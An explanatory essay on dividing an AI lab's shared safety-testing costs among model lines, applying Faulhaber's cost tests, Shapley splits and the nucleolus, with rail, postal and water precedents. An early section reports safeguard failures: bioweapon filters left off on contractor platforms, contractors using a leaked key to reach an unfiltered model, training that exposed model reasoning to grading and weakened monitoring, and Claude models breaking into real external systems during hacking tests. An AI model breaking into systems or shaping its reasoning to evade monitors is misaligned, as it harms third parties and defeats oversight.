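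AISI's results suggest a weakness in the benchmark condition. If newer models gain more from large token budgets, two models could get the same score on a light-weight benchmark but perform very differently when an attacker lets them run for longer. Comparing models at several token budgets would make the condition more reliable, but the benchmarks would no longer be light-weight.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies when a model needs a new risk analysis, so that other models can rely on existing ones. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all the models whose catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. It also publishes a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months, and expects to group similar models together if it can justify doing so.

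The policy doesn't put a number on "significantly", though an earlier version set numerical thresholds. From October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because teams were prioritising frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. In the invented example's terms, run costs had begun to crowd out spending on infrastructure.

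OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers updated models and distilled ones (smaller models that learn from a larger model's output) if their abilities increase unexpectedly. A model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below its "High" danger level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. OpenAI also expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because it can reuse existing ones and much of the evidence from testing them with attacks.

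The exception for distilled models becomes less useful as large models become more capable, because it no longer covers a small model once the large model it learned from reaches the High level. In the same version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the level above High. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that level in hacking, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The 2025 rules may therefore have changed.

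The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties and uses the EU's idea directly. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model is similarly safe or safer, if its abilities haven't materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception could cause trouble if the planned release is delayed. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model, to see whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

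Google DeepMind builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It uses early-warning tests to see whether a model is approaching one (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an outside summary, a first external release or a meaningful jump in capability triggers an assessment. If each new small model counts as a first release, Google DeepMind would have to assess it even when a larger model had already passed, whereas Anthropic's policy would let it share the larger model's analysis.

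The rules also treat small improvements differently. A model slightly better than its predecessor at hacking might fail the EU's condition, which allows only a negligible margin, without being significantly more capable in Anthropic's sense. Many small improvements can add up to a large one. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by comparing new models with those Anthropic has already analysed, which may be older than the last release.

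Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5.5 partly by inference from Opus 5.5. Sonnet was less capable on most tests, but such inference has limits because a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger at one dangerous task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. That comparison is between generations rather than sizes, but it shows that a model with a better average can still do worse on many tasks.

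Evidence about abilities also transfers between models better than evidence about behaviour. On Anthropic's test of harmful requests to a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both refused more often than Opus 5.5 and less often than Mythos 5.1. A lab that knew only the two larger models' results could not have predicted how the smaller models would do. A lab could reasonably skip a weapons study for a small model based on a larger model's results, but skipping the refusal test would be much less reasonable.

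### When one fault affects every line

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If every line depends on the same filter, a fault in it can leave them all unprotected, and if one model's results are used in place of another's, any error in them carries over. In its second Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large shared fault.

The fault affected the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers to produce training data. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons didn't run on any of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many lacked screening that could reliably keep out someone who wanted to make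 such a weapon.

The fault came from a setting meant only for Anthropic's internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. It didn't depend on how well the filters worked or which model a contractor was using. More attacks on a model's safeguards through the normal product would not have revealed it, because the filters were running there. The usual monitoring couldn't reveal it either, because the platform kept no log of the flagged traffic for reviewers.

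Anthropic later had Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. The February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of danger.

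The Next Web also reports that a few contractors used a flaw in the same platforms to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. This weakness, too, was in the route to the models rather than in any one model.

A mistake in training can also spread across a lab's models. Anthropic relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to check for bad intentions. If training rewards a model for how that reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but is less informative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes Anthropic's estimates of the share of training episodes in which the reasoning was accidentally exposed to grading: 0.2% for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for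 Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all the causes, and then found more. It thinks the exposure substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning.

Faults in test environments can affect several models too. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. It has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. The first search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. The incidents may have had different causes, but the test environments would be the first place to look for a common one.

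Suppose a monitoring system has a 5% chance per year of developing a serious hidden fault. If three of a lab's model lines share one system, there is a 5% chance that all three lose protection at once. If each line has its own independent system, that chance is only 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one line loses protection rises to about 14%. The expected number of unprotected lines is 0.15 in both cases. Sharing is worse if a failure in all three lines does more than three times the harm of a failure in one, for example because the lab then has no safe model to offer its customers or to use for checking the others.

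Separate systems are rarely so independent in practice. Three teams at one company could all overlook the contractor platforms, and three faults take longer to repair than one. A shared programme also has more money to spend on preventing faults. If the invented lab used $5m of its $30m saving to pay outsiders to check the shared infrastructure, the programme would cost $75m and the degree of economies of scope would be 25/75, or 0.33. The outsiders would need to look beyond the lab's own logs, because a setting that turns off logging would hide the same traffic from them.

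## What is the most, and the least, that one model line should be charged?

The most a model line should be charged is the cost of testing it separately, and the least is what the lab would save by dropping it. In 1975 the economist Gerald Faulhaber turned these limits into formal tests for public and regulated enterprises. Regulators of railways, postal services and telephone companies have since used them, so there is a long record of how they work in practice.

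### A ceiling and a floor

Let C(G) be the yearly cost of providing everything that a group of lines G needs and nothing else, and let x(G) be the total that the lab charges the group. A group can be a single line. N stands for all the lines, and N − G for the lines outside the group. The two tests are then:

stand-alone cost test: x(G) ≤ C(G)

incremental cost test: x(G) ≥ C(N) − C(N − G)

Under the stand-alone test, the most a group should be charged is its stand-alone cost. Under the incremental test, the least it should be charged is its incremental cost. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, uses the stand-alone test to find the source of a cross-subsidy and the incremental test to find the recipient.

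If the charges exactly cover the total cost, the two tests are equivalent. The other lines must pay whatever group G doesn't, so x(N − G) = C(N) − x(G). If G pays no more than C(G), the other lines pay at least C(N) − C(G), which is their incremental cost. Conversely, if the other lines pay at least their incremental cost, G pays no more than C(G). Sidak, in *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products*, calls this equivalence Faulhaber's central contribution.

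A cross-subsidy is a split in which some lines are charged more than their stand-alone cost and others less than their incremental cost. A split is in the core if no line or group of lines is charged more than its stand-alone cost. The term "core" comes from game theory, where it refers to the splits that no group could improve on for itself by leaving and making its own arrangements.

### Splitting the bill by revenue

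The invented lab spends $50m a year on infrastructure. Each line pays its own run costs, so the limits below cover only the infrastructure.

| Group | Ceiling (stand-alone cost) | Floor (incremental cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | $10m | $0 |
| Mid | $20m | $0 |
| Large | $50m | $30m |
| Small and Mid | $20m | $0 |
| Small and Large | $50m | $30m |
| Mid and Large | $50m | $40m |

Mid's floor is zero because Large would still need the basic suite and the agent-testing layer if the lab dropped Mid. The floor for Mid and Large together is $40m, more than their two separate floors combined, because the lab could do without the agent-testing layer only if it dropped both.

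Many companies would divide the bill in proportion to revenue. Suppose Small brings in 20% of the lab's revenue, Mid 50% and Large 30%. Small then pays $10m, Mid $25m and Large $15m. Mid pays $5m more than its own infrastructure would cost, and Large pays only half the cost of the specialist tests that only it uses. Small and Mid together pay $35m for what they could build for $20m, and the extra $15m equals the gap between Large's payment and its floor.

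*Regulatory Approaches to Cost Allocation* (Dodgson, Holder and colleagues, 2001), a report for Britain's rail regulator, lists revenue as one of three common bases for what accountants call fully distributed costs, along with output and attributable cost (the cost that each product clearly causes by itself). The report quotes a 1986 textbook that calls economists' criticisms of these methods "scathing". The main criticism is that the choice between them is arbitrary and can make a very large difference.

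Including run costs, Small causes $2m of cost by itself, Mid $6m and Large $42m. If the lab divides the $20m of shared infrastructure in those proportions and also charges Large for its specialist tests, Large pays $46.8m, over three times its charge under the revenue split.

The lab could still divide costs by revenue and pass both tests if it split the cost of each component only among the lines that use it. All three lines would share the basic suite, Mid and Large would share the agent-testing layer, and Large would pay for the specialist tests. A split like this is always in the core, because any group of lines pays nothing for components it doesn't use and at most the full cost of those it does, which is what it would pay alone.

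| Way of dividing the $50m | Small | Mid | Large | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by revenue | $10m | $25m | $15m | No |
| Each component by its users' revenue | $2m | $11.25m | $36.75m | Yes |
| Shared part by attributable cost | $0.8m | $2.4m | $46.8m | Yes |
| Everything by stand-alone cost | $6.25m | $12.5m | $31.25m | Yes |

The last method passes here partly by luck. If the specialist tests cost $60m instead of $30m, the method would charge Large about $58.2m, which is less than the cost of the tests that only Large needs.

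### Checking groups as well as single lines

Now suppose the lab charges Small $8m, Mid $18m and Large $24m. Each line pays less than its ceiling, the stand-alone cost, but Small and Mid together pay $26m when they could share the same infrastructure for $20m. The extra $6m covers the gap between Large's $24m charge and its $30m floor. A manager who only checked each line against its ceiling would miss this and approve the split.

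The incremental test can mislead in the same way. If the charges are $13m for Small, $5m for Mid and $32m for Large, each line's charge is above its own floor. But the charges for Mid and Large total $37m, which is $3m below their joint floor. Small's charge covers the difference, so it funds part of an agent-testing layer that Small never uses.

Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, looked back on thirty years of the tests and warned that people had often misunderstood and misapplied them. With two model lines, checking each one is enough, because the only other group is both lines together. With three, the lab must either check pairs as well or apply both tests to every line. Applying both tests works because each pair leaves out exactly one line, and the pair's ceiling is equivalent to that line's floor. With four lines, applying both tests to each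 line is no longer enough, because one pair can subsidise the other even when every line passes.

A lab with n lines has 2ⁿ − 2 groups to check, not counting the whole. That is 6 groups for three lines, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. Dividing the cost of each component among its users makes these checks unnecessary, because the result is certain to pass.

### How much the tests leave open

The tests rule out some splits, but more than one split can pass them. In the example, Large can be charged anything from $30m to $50m. At $50m it gets no benefit from sharing, but the split is still in the core. According to Dodgson and colleagues, economic theory gives a set of minimum requirements but no single correct allocation.

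Economists often use Ramsey pricing to choose within the core. It puts more of the shared cost on customers who would buy almost as much at a higher price, which covers the cost while distorting purchases as little as possible. But Ramsey prices can fall outside the core, because they depend on demand and the two tests depend only on cost. The Shapley split uses only costs and gives a single answer.

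Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose testing one line costs $10m, any two lines $12m, and all three $20m because coordination gets much harder with three. A single programme is the cheapest way to test all three, since testing one pair together and the third line separately would cost $22m. But no pair should pay more than the $12m it would cost to test alone. The charges for the three possible pairs can then add up to at most $36m. That total counts each line twice, so the three lines can pay at most $18m of the $20m bill. The lab would have to break one of the limits or pay the last $2m centrally.

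### Imaginary railways

Since 1985, the US freight rail regulator has used the stand-alone test to protect captive shippers, which are customers that depend on a single railway, such as coal-burning power stations. The regulator previously used fully distributed costs to set minimum prices and later maximum ones. Willig and Baumol write in *Using Competition as a Guide* that the minimum prices often stopped railways from undercutting trucks even where rail was cheaper. They cite estimates that moving freight by truck instead of rail wasted more than $1bn a year between 1950 and 1980.

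Willig and Baumol helped develop the theory behind the new test, so they were not neutral. Their main argument is that over a third of railway costs are fixed or common, and any way of assigning those costs to particular traffic is arbitrary, but the stand-alone test doesn't require assigning them. A shipper wins by finding a group of customers, including itself, that pays more than an efficient new railway would need to charge to serve them. Below that ceiling, railways can set prices according to demand.

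In practice, the shipper has to design the new railway. *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation* (Pittman, 2010) gives examples. One shipper invented the West Texas Railroad, with 1,400 miles of route between Wyoming coal mines and eleven power stations. Another invented the 3,000-mile Overland Railroad, and the regulator's appendix on its design, operation and revenue ran to almost 100 pages. In a third case, one question was whether imaginary trains should wait 30, 45, 60 or 90 minutes when one railway hands traffic to another.

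Pittman, an economist at the US Justice Department, objects first to the expense and delay. Shippers' legal costs came close to $5m in recent full cases, not including what the railways and the regulator spent. In one case, the regulator ruled in 1996 and was still considering how to deal with new information in 2007.

The other objection is that the test has little to do with the theory it came from. Faulhaber wanted to know how much an enterprise that just breaks even could charge before its customers had reason to leave and supply themselves. But US railways are allowed to make profits, and new ones almost never appear. Faulhaber also denied that prices which pass the tests are necessarily fair. Pittman argues that if regulators care about fairness to captive shippers, they should debate the prices directly, and could simply cap the ratio of price to variable cost.

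The two tests are no longer equivalent when the charges include a profit. Suppose the lab's central safety team bills $60m for infrastructure that costs $50m, charging Small $10m, Mid $18m and Large $32m. Small and Mid together pay $8m more than their ceiling, but Large pays more than its floor. No model line receives a cross-subsidy, because the central team keeps the extra money. For this reason, Faulhaber wrote in 2005 that the stand-alone tests are "not helpful" when a firm makes economic profits.

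Shippers now rarely use the test. The Surface Transportation Board's *Quarterly Report of Rate Complaint Cases* (2026) lists 38 entries for full stand-alone cases since 1996. The regulator found the rates unreasonable in 8 and reasonable in 11, while 17 ended in settlements and shippers withdrew 2. The last entry that ended in a ruling dates from 2016, and no case of any kind was pending in June 2026. The settlements make the record hard to interpret, because the threat of a case may have led some railways to lower their prices.

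The test still has defenders. InterVISTAS's *An Examination of the STB's Approach to Freight Rail Rate Regulation* (2016) concluded that it had "stood the test of time" and was justifiable in some cases, according to Rail Voices' *New government report fails to clear the air over railroad rate disputes*. In 2019 a Surface Transportation Board task force suggested simplifying the test considerably and adding a new method based on the existing railway's network. The railways' trade association, AAR (2019), was pleased that the task force had affirmed the test's "economic soundness", though its members have an interest in keeping a test that is expensive to use against them.

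Replacing it has also been difficult. The regulator adopted a procedure called Final Offer Rate Review in December 2022, but a court struck it down in August 2024 and the regulator removed it the next year, according to the Intermodal Association of North America.

### Letters, parcels and telephone calls

The US Postal Service has a legal monopoly on letters but competes with private companies for parcels. Under a 2006 law, letters must not subsidise parcels, each competitive product must cover the costs it causes, and competitive products together must pay an appropriate share of overhead.

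The first requirement is hard to check when a firm loses money. A parcel service can then fail to cover its incremental cost without any letter customer overpaying, because the shortfall adds to the firm's loss. Sidak would therefore use only the stand-alone test in loss-making years, but whether a year shows a loss can depend on accounting. The Postal Service reported a loss of $5.3bn for 2014, which became a small profit when Sidak replaced a legally fixed charge for retirees' health benefits with an estimate of their actual cost.

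A lab would face the same problem if head office paid part of the bill. Suppose it paid $20m and charged Small $5m, Mid $10m and Large $15m. Large would be $15m below its floor, but no line or group of lines would be above its ceiling. Head office would be subsidizing Large, with no cross-subsidy from Small or Mid.

When Sidak wrote in 2015, the Postal Service was also making the mistake of checking products one at a time. It attributed costs to individual products but not to groups, so the test could miss costs that several parcel services shared only with each other. One study for the postal regulator suggested that the official figures might understate incremental cost by less than 3% of variable cost, while another put the gap at about 22% of total cost in 2013.

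European authorities have dealt with the problem of losses by combining the tests. Under both Swiss postal law and the European Commission's 2001 decision on Deutsche Post, a cross-subsidy exists only when one service fails to cover its incremental cost and another earns more than its stand-alone cost (Haller, Jaag and Trinkner, *Funding Universal Services*, 2019). By that definition, the lab whose head office pays $20m has no cross-subsidy.

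Splitting shared costs by revenue can overcharge a product when much of its revenue is passed on to other companies. In 1998 Britain's competition authority investigated what BT, the dominant phone company, charged for calls to mobile phones. BT had divided many of its costs by turnover. Calls to mobiles brought in far more money per minute than other calls, mostly because BT had to pass much of it on to the mobile companies. BT therefore assigned these calls far more of its own costs as well. The authority divided most of these costs by call minutes instead. A lab could make BT's mistake with a model line sold mainly through resellers if it counted the resellers' share of the price as revenue.

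Britain's telecoms regulator, Oftel, considered Ramsey pricing for the fees that rival companies paid to use BT's network. It found the method too opaque and impractical, partly because nobody had the necessary demand data. Oftel instead spread common costs in proportion to incremental costs, a rule that would charge the invented lab's Large line $46.8m. Oftel knew the rule was arbitrary and chose it largely because companies could understand it.

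American economists disagreed about how much allocation was needed. Alfred Kahn argued in 1996 that the US telecoms regulator should abandon its attempt to divide the cost of networks that would carry both phone calls and video. Berg and Weisman (1991), in *Incremental Costs for Incremental Decisions in Telecommunications*, preferred incremental cost as the benchmark, and thought a rough estimate of it was better than a precise calculation of the wrong number.

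### When a team cannot leave

Inside a lab, a model team has even less choice than a captive shipper. IIASA, an international research institute, describes three neighbouring cities that can either build a joint water system or pay a lot more for separate ones. If the joint system charges one city more than its own system would cost, that city can leave. Mid's team can't leave, because the lab controls its budget and decides which tests its model must pass, so charging Mid $25m would not break up the shared programme. It also wouldn't directly change what the lab spends, since the $5m overcharge only moves money between two of the lab's own budgets.

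Swiss Post provides a partial comparison. It has to offer some services that lose money, such as daily delivery, and since 2013 it has been allowed to shift their cost to its more profitable services through internal payments. In a simulation by Haller and colleagues, this left customers about 4% better off on average than dividing the cost in proportion to volume. The gain came entirely from changes in the prices customers paid, so a lab whose internal charges don't affect its prices would get no such benefit.

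The floor is still useful inside a lab. It shows that Large must bring in at least $30m a year, beyond its run costs and all its other costs to the lab, to justify the tests that exist only because of it. A charge of $15m would understate that amount by half. The ceiling is mainly a standard of fairness, and it can stop a powerful team from shifting its costs onto others. No competitor or regulator enforces it, so it has an effect only if head office chooses to enforce it.

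A lab can avoid most of the trouble over imaginary railways by calculating the floors first. It needs a record of which lines use each test suite, sandbox and monitoring system, and what each one costs. Only Large uses the specialist tests, and only Mid and Large use the agent-testing layer, so the costs of these two items give every floor in the table. Since the charges add up to $50m, each line's ceiling is $50m minus the combined floor for the other lines.

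This shortcut assumes that the existing infrastructure is the cheapest way to serve every group. If Small could buy the $4m outside suite considered earlier, $4m would be the most it should be charged. A charge of $8m would seem reasonable from the usage record but would be twice what Small's tests need to cost. Small's team would have good reason to look for a low quote, and Large's team would have good reason to dispute it. Berg and Weisman warned regulators against costing rules that interested parties can manipulate. Head office would need its own test experts to judge whether the $4m suite was good enough.

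## How does a Shapley split divide the bill?

Suppose the model lines join the testing programme one at a time, and each pays the cost it adds when it joins. A line's Shapley charge is the average of its payments over every possible joining order. Under the core, Large could pay anything from $30m to $50m, but the Shapley split gives a single figure. Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to value each player's part in a game, and economists later applied it to runways, pipelines and company overheads.

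### Six orders of joining

Three lines can join in six orders. If Mid comes first, it pays $20m for the basic suite and the agent-testing layer. Large then adds $30m for the specialist tests, and Small adds nothing, because the programme already includes every test Small needs.

| Order of joining | Small adds | Mid adds | Large adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Mid, Large | $10m | $10m | $30m |
| Small, Large, Mid | $10m | $0 | $40m |
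| Mid, Small, Large | $0 | $20m | $30m |
| Mid, Large, Small | $0 | $20m | $30m |
| Large, Small, Mid | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| Large, Mid, Small | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| Average | $3.33m | $8.33m | $38.33m |

Every row adds up to $50m, so the averages do too. The orders are imaginary, and the split averages over them so that a line's charge doesn't depend on when the lab released it. If the lab charged by release date instead and Large came first, Large would pay the full $50m.

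With n lines, the general formula for line i is:

charge for i = sum over all groups G that include i of [(g − 1)! × (n − g)! ÷ n!] × [C(G) − C(G without i)]

Here g is the number of lines in G, and C(G) is what the group would cost alone. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the other members of G arrive first and i arrives next. Mid arrives first in a third of the orders and adds $20m. In a sixth of them, it arrives after Small but before Large and adds $10m. In the rest, it arrives after Large and adds nothing. Mid's part of the bill is therefore a third of $20m plus a sixth of $10m, or $8.33m.

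### Dividing each layer among its users

A much shorter way to get the same answer is to divide each component equally among the lines that need it. Small pays a third of the basic suite, or $3.33m. Mid pays the same plus half of the agent-testing layer, and Large pays the same as Mid plus $30m for the specialist tests.

The two methods agree because, in any order, the first line that needs a component pays for it. Mid comes before Large in half of the orders, so each pays for the agent-testing layer half the time.

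This shortcut comes from the problem of sharing runway costs. A runway long enough for the largest planes can also take all the smaller ones, so serving a group of planes costs as much as serving the largest one. Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that the Shapley split is easy to calculate whenever costs have this form. The split matches a rule that others had already proposed for landing charges. According to Thomson's *Cost allocation and airport problems* (2014), people often come up with the rule themselves when they first see the problem, and ranchers have long used it to share the cost of maintaining irrigation ditches.

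In *Aircraft Landing Fees* (1977), Littlechild and Thompson used the Shapley split and a rival method, the nucleolus, to suggest rules of thumb for sharing runway costs. They ignored congestion because it was negligible at most airports. That assumption is reasonable for a test suite but not for a red team's hours, which are mostly a run cost.

The Shapley split passes both of Faulhaber's tests. Small and Mid together pay $11.67m for infrastructure that would cost them $20m without Large. Large pays $8.33m more than its floor, and Mid and Large together pay $6.67m more than theirs. With run costs included, the full bills are $5.33m for Small, $14.33m for Mid and $50.33m for Large.

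### The properties behind the formula

Shapley derived the formula from a few properties that a division should have. Salant and Watkins (1996), in *Cost-Allocation Principles for Pipeline Capacity and Usage*, state these properties for shared costs. Lines that affect costs in the same way pay the same. A line that adds no cost to any group pays nothing. The division is additive, so splitting two bills separately and adding the results gives the same charges as splitting the combined bill. Only the Shapley split has all three properties and covers the whole cost.

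Additivity is the least obvious of these, since it concerns bookkeeping more than fairness. It is useful because nobody can change the charges by combining two items on one invoice or billing them separately.

For runway-like costs, an even shorter list is enough. *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* (1982), by Pradeep Dubey, derives the split from a few natural properties of landing charges, and Thomson reports another derivation, by Moulin and Shenker, that doesn't need additivity. It assumes only that lines with equal needs pay equal amounts, and that a line's charge doesn't depend on the cost of things it doesn't use. In the invented example, these two assumptions settle every charge:

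1. Suppose all three lines needed only the basic suite. Equal needs mean equal charges, so each would pay $3.33m.
2. Now let Mid and Large need the agent-testing layer too. Small doesn't use it, so Small still pays $3.33m. The other two have equal needs and share the remaining $16.67m, or $8.33m each.
3. Finally, let Large need the specialist tests. Mid doesn't use them, so Mid still pays $8.33m and Large pays the other $38.33m.

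Anyone who dislikes the result therefore has to reject one of the two assumptions. The easier one to reject is that equal needs justify equal charges, because Small pays as much for the basic suite as Large does, even though Large might earn ten times as much.

The economist Martin Shubik brought Shapley's idea into company accounting with *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing* (1962). The paper examines the control problems that arise when companies assign joint costs by the usual conventions. Shubik suggested using Shapley's properties as rules for an accounting system. The resulting charges could inform decisions such as whether to make a major investment, introduce a product, drop a product line or merge departments.

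Shubik returned to the proposal in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984). Economists usually ask how much cost one more product adds to what a company already makes. Shubik described the Shapley split as an extension of this approach, because it averages a product's added cost over all the combinations of other products it could join. Many economists would rather not allocate joint costs at all, but Shubik thought this objection only worked if they could offer a better practical method. He also admitted that in 1962 he had said too little about how much work it takes to describe a real company in the form the theory requires.

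The charges can be misleading when a lab is deciding whether to drop a product line, one of the decisions on Shubik's list. Suppose Mid earns the lab $5m a year after all costs except infrastructure. With a charge of $8.33m, it appears to lose $3.33m. But Mid's incremental cost is zero, so dropping it would save nothing on infrastructure and the lab would lose $5m a year.

### When the split falls outside the core

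The Shapley split always lies in the core if a line never adds more cost when more lines are already in the programme. Suppose the lines join in some order, and consider any group of them. When a member of the group joins, outsiders may already be in the programme, but they can't increase the cost it adds. The group's payments therefore can't total more than it would cost to serve the group alone. This is true for every order, so it is also true for the Shapley split, which averages over all orders.

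Runway-like costs always meet this condition. For example, Large adds $50m if it joins first, $40m if it joins after Small, and $30m if it joins after Mid. Other costs may not meet it, because some savings are available only once.

Suppose instead that testing each of the three lines costs $12m alone. The lab can adapt Large's tools for one other line, which saves $6m, but its engineers can't support a second adaptation. Small and Large then cost $18m together, as do Mid and Large, while Small and Mid cost $24m and all three cost $30m. Small adds $6m if it joins Large alone, but the full $12m if Mid has already used the one adaptation.

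The Shapley charges are $8m for Large and $11m each for Small and Mid. Large and Small are together charged $19m for tests that would cost $18m without Mid, so the split is outside the core. The only split in the core charges Large $6m and the others $12m each, which gives Large the entire saving. Pairing Large with either Small or Mid saves money, but pairing Small with Mid saves nothing.

Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, give an exact test for whether a Shapley split among three participants is in the core. The test uses what each pair could save by itself, as a share of what all three save together. If these shares are a, b and c, with c the largest, the split is in the core when c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4. In the example, a is 0 and b and c are both 1, so the split is not in the core.

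The example is close to passing the test. If the lab could adapt Large's tools for the remaining line too, and this saved at least another $1.5m, the Shapley split would be in the core. The second adaptation would have to save as much as the first, $6m, for each line to add no more cost to a larger programme than to a smaller one. Meeting that condition guarantees that the split is in the core, but it is stricter than necessary. Dehez and Pacini calculate that, among all three-participant cases where a core exists, the Shapley split lies in it 64% of the time, while only 30% meet the stricter condition. They treat all combinations of savings as equally likely, so these percentages don't measure how often real cost-sharing problems pass.

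*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compared seven ways of sharing the 83.82 million kronor cost of a water system among six groups of towns in southern Sweden. The Shapley split charged three neighbouring groups a total of 430,000 kronor more than they would have paid for a system of their own. The excess was only about 1.6% of their cost, but it could give them a reason to leave.

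### A second Mid line

The Shapley split depends on how many lines the lab counts. Suppose the lab divides Mid into two lines with the same needs, perhaps one for coding and one for office work, and the infrastructure still costs $50m. Four lines now share the basic suite and three share the agent-testing layer.

| | Small | Mid | Second Mid | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $3.33m | $8.33m | – | $38.33m |
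| After | $2.5m | $5.83m | $5.83m | $35.83m |

The lab does no more testing than before, but the two Mid lines' combined share rises from $8.33m to $11.67m, while the shares for Small and Large fall. This is reasonable if the second line is a new product that needs the same tests, because the cost is then split among more products, but not if the lab has only given one model two names. Fable and Mythos, the same model with different safeguards, are a hard case.

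Airports avoid much of this problem because they usually divide the cost among landings rather than airlines, and an airline that splits in two still makes the same number of landings. The Swedish researchers had to choose their units more arbitrarily. They combined the region's 18 municipalities into six units to avoid estimating the cost of 262,143 possible groupings. They warned that dividing each unit's bill among its members afterwards might not give the same charges as treating all 18 municipalities separately.

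A lab could also weight the users. Thomson describes a version that divides each layer in proportion to its users' weights. If each half of Mid has a weight of one half, the charges return to their original levels, and the two halves pay $4.17m each. Weighting by revenue produces the earlier split of each component by its users' revenue. Weights deal with the objection that Small shouldn't pay as much for the basic suite as Large, but head office then has to choose and defend them. Shubik pointed out that management already decides how many participants a company has, since it draws the boundaries between departments.

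### The nucleolus

The nucleolus is the main alternative to the Shapley split in game theory. Each group's saving is its stand-alone cost minus what it pays under the split, and the nucleolus makes the smallest of these savings as large as possible. If several splits tie, it makes the next-smallest saving as large as possible, and so on.

Under the Shapley split of the main example, Mid and Large save the least as a pair. They pay $46.67m instead of $50m, saving $3.33m, while Small saves $6.67m. These two savings always add up to $10m, so the smaller one can be at most $5m. To reach that, Small must pay $5m. If Mid then pays $7.5m and Large pays $37.5m, the next-smallest savings, those of Small with Mid and Small with Large, are equal at $7.5m each.

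The nucleolus makes the smallest saving that any group gets from the shared programme as large as possible, and it is in the core whenever the core isn't empty. In the example with one possible adaptation, it charges Large $6m and the others $12m each. The choice between this and the Shapley split depends largely on whether participants can leave. Model teams can't, so a lab might reasonably prefer the Shapley charges, which give Small and Mid $1m each of the saving.

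The nucleolus isn't additive, so the charges can depend on whether the bill is split up. If the invented lab applied it to each of the three layers of infrastructure separately, the charges would total $3.33m, $8.33m and $38.33m, the same as the Shapley split. Applied to one combined bill, it gives $5m, $7.5m and $37.5m, so Small's team would prefer separate bills and Large's team would prefer a combined one.

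The nucleolus can also make a line's charge depend on tests that the line doesn't use. If the agent-testing layer cost $2m instead of $10m, Small would pay $4m under the nucleolus rather than $5m. Small's Shapley charge would be $3.33m in both cases.

Another weakness of the Shapley split is that it divides an overrun on the joint project equally among all the participants. If coordinating the invented lab's three lines unexpectedly cost $3m, each line would pay another $1m, raising Small's charge by 30% and Large's by less than 3%. Young and colleagues found this equal division questionable. They also questioned the nucleolus, which, unlike the Shapley split, can lower a participant's charge after an overrun. It did so for one group of towns when they added an overrun of 4 million kronor to the Swedish project. They preferred a variant called the proportional nucleolus, which divides an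 overrun in proportion to what each participant saves by taking part.

Without a shortcut, both methods require a lab to estimate the stand-alone cost of every possible group of lines, which means 1,023 figures for ten lines and over a million for twenty. Shubik thought companies could quickly rule out many of these combinations. With runway-like costs, the lab needs only the cost of each layer and a list of the lines that use it.

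### The method used for dams

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government corporation that builds dams, proposed early versions of the separable-costs method in the 1930s, according to *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (1986), by Tijs and Driessen. The later version, separable costs-remaining benefits, became the usual one for American reservoirs that serve several purposes. Each participant pays its incremental cost, which engineers call its separable cost, and a share of whatever remains:

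charge for i = separable cost of i + remaining cost × (remaining benefit of i ÷ sum of all remaining benefits)

The most a participant would pay is the lower of its benefit from the project and its stand-alone cost. Its remaining benefit is that amount minus its separable cost.

If every line in the main example brings in more than its tests would cost alone, each line's willingness to pay equals its stand-alone cost. Only Large has a separable cost, which is $30m. The remaining benefits are $10m for Small, $20m for Mid and $20m for Large. Dividing the other $20m of the bill in those proportions means Small pays $4m, Mid pays $8m and Large pays $38m, including its separable cost.

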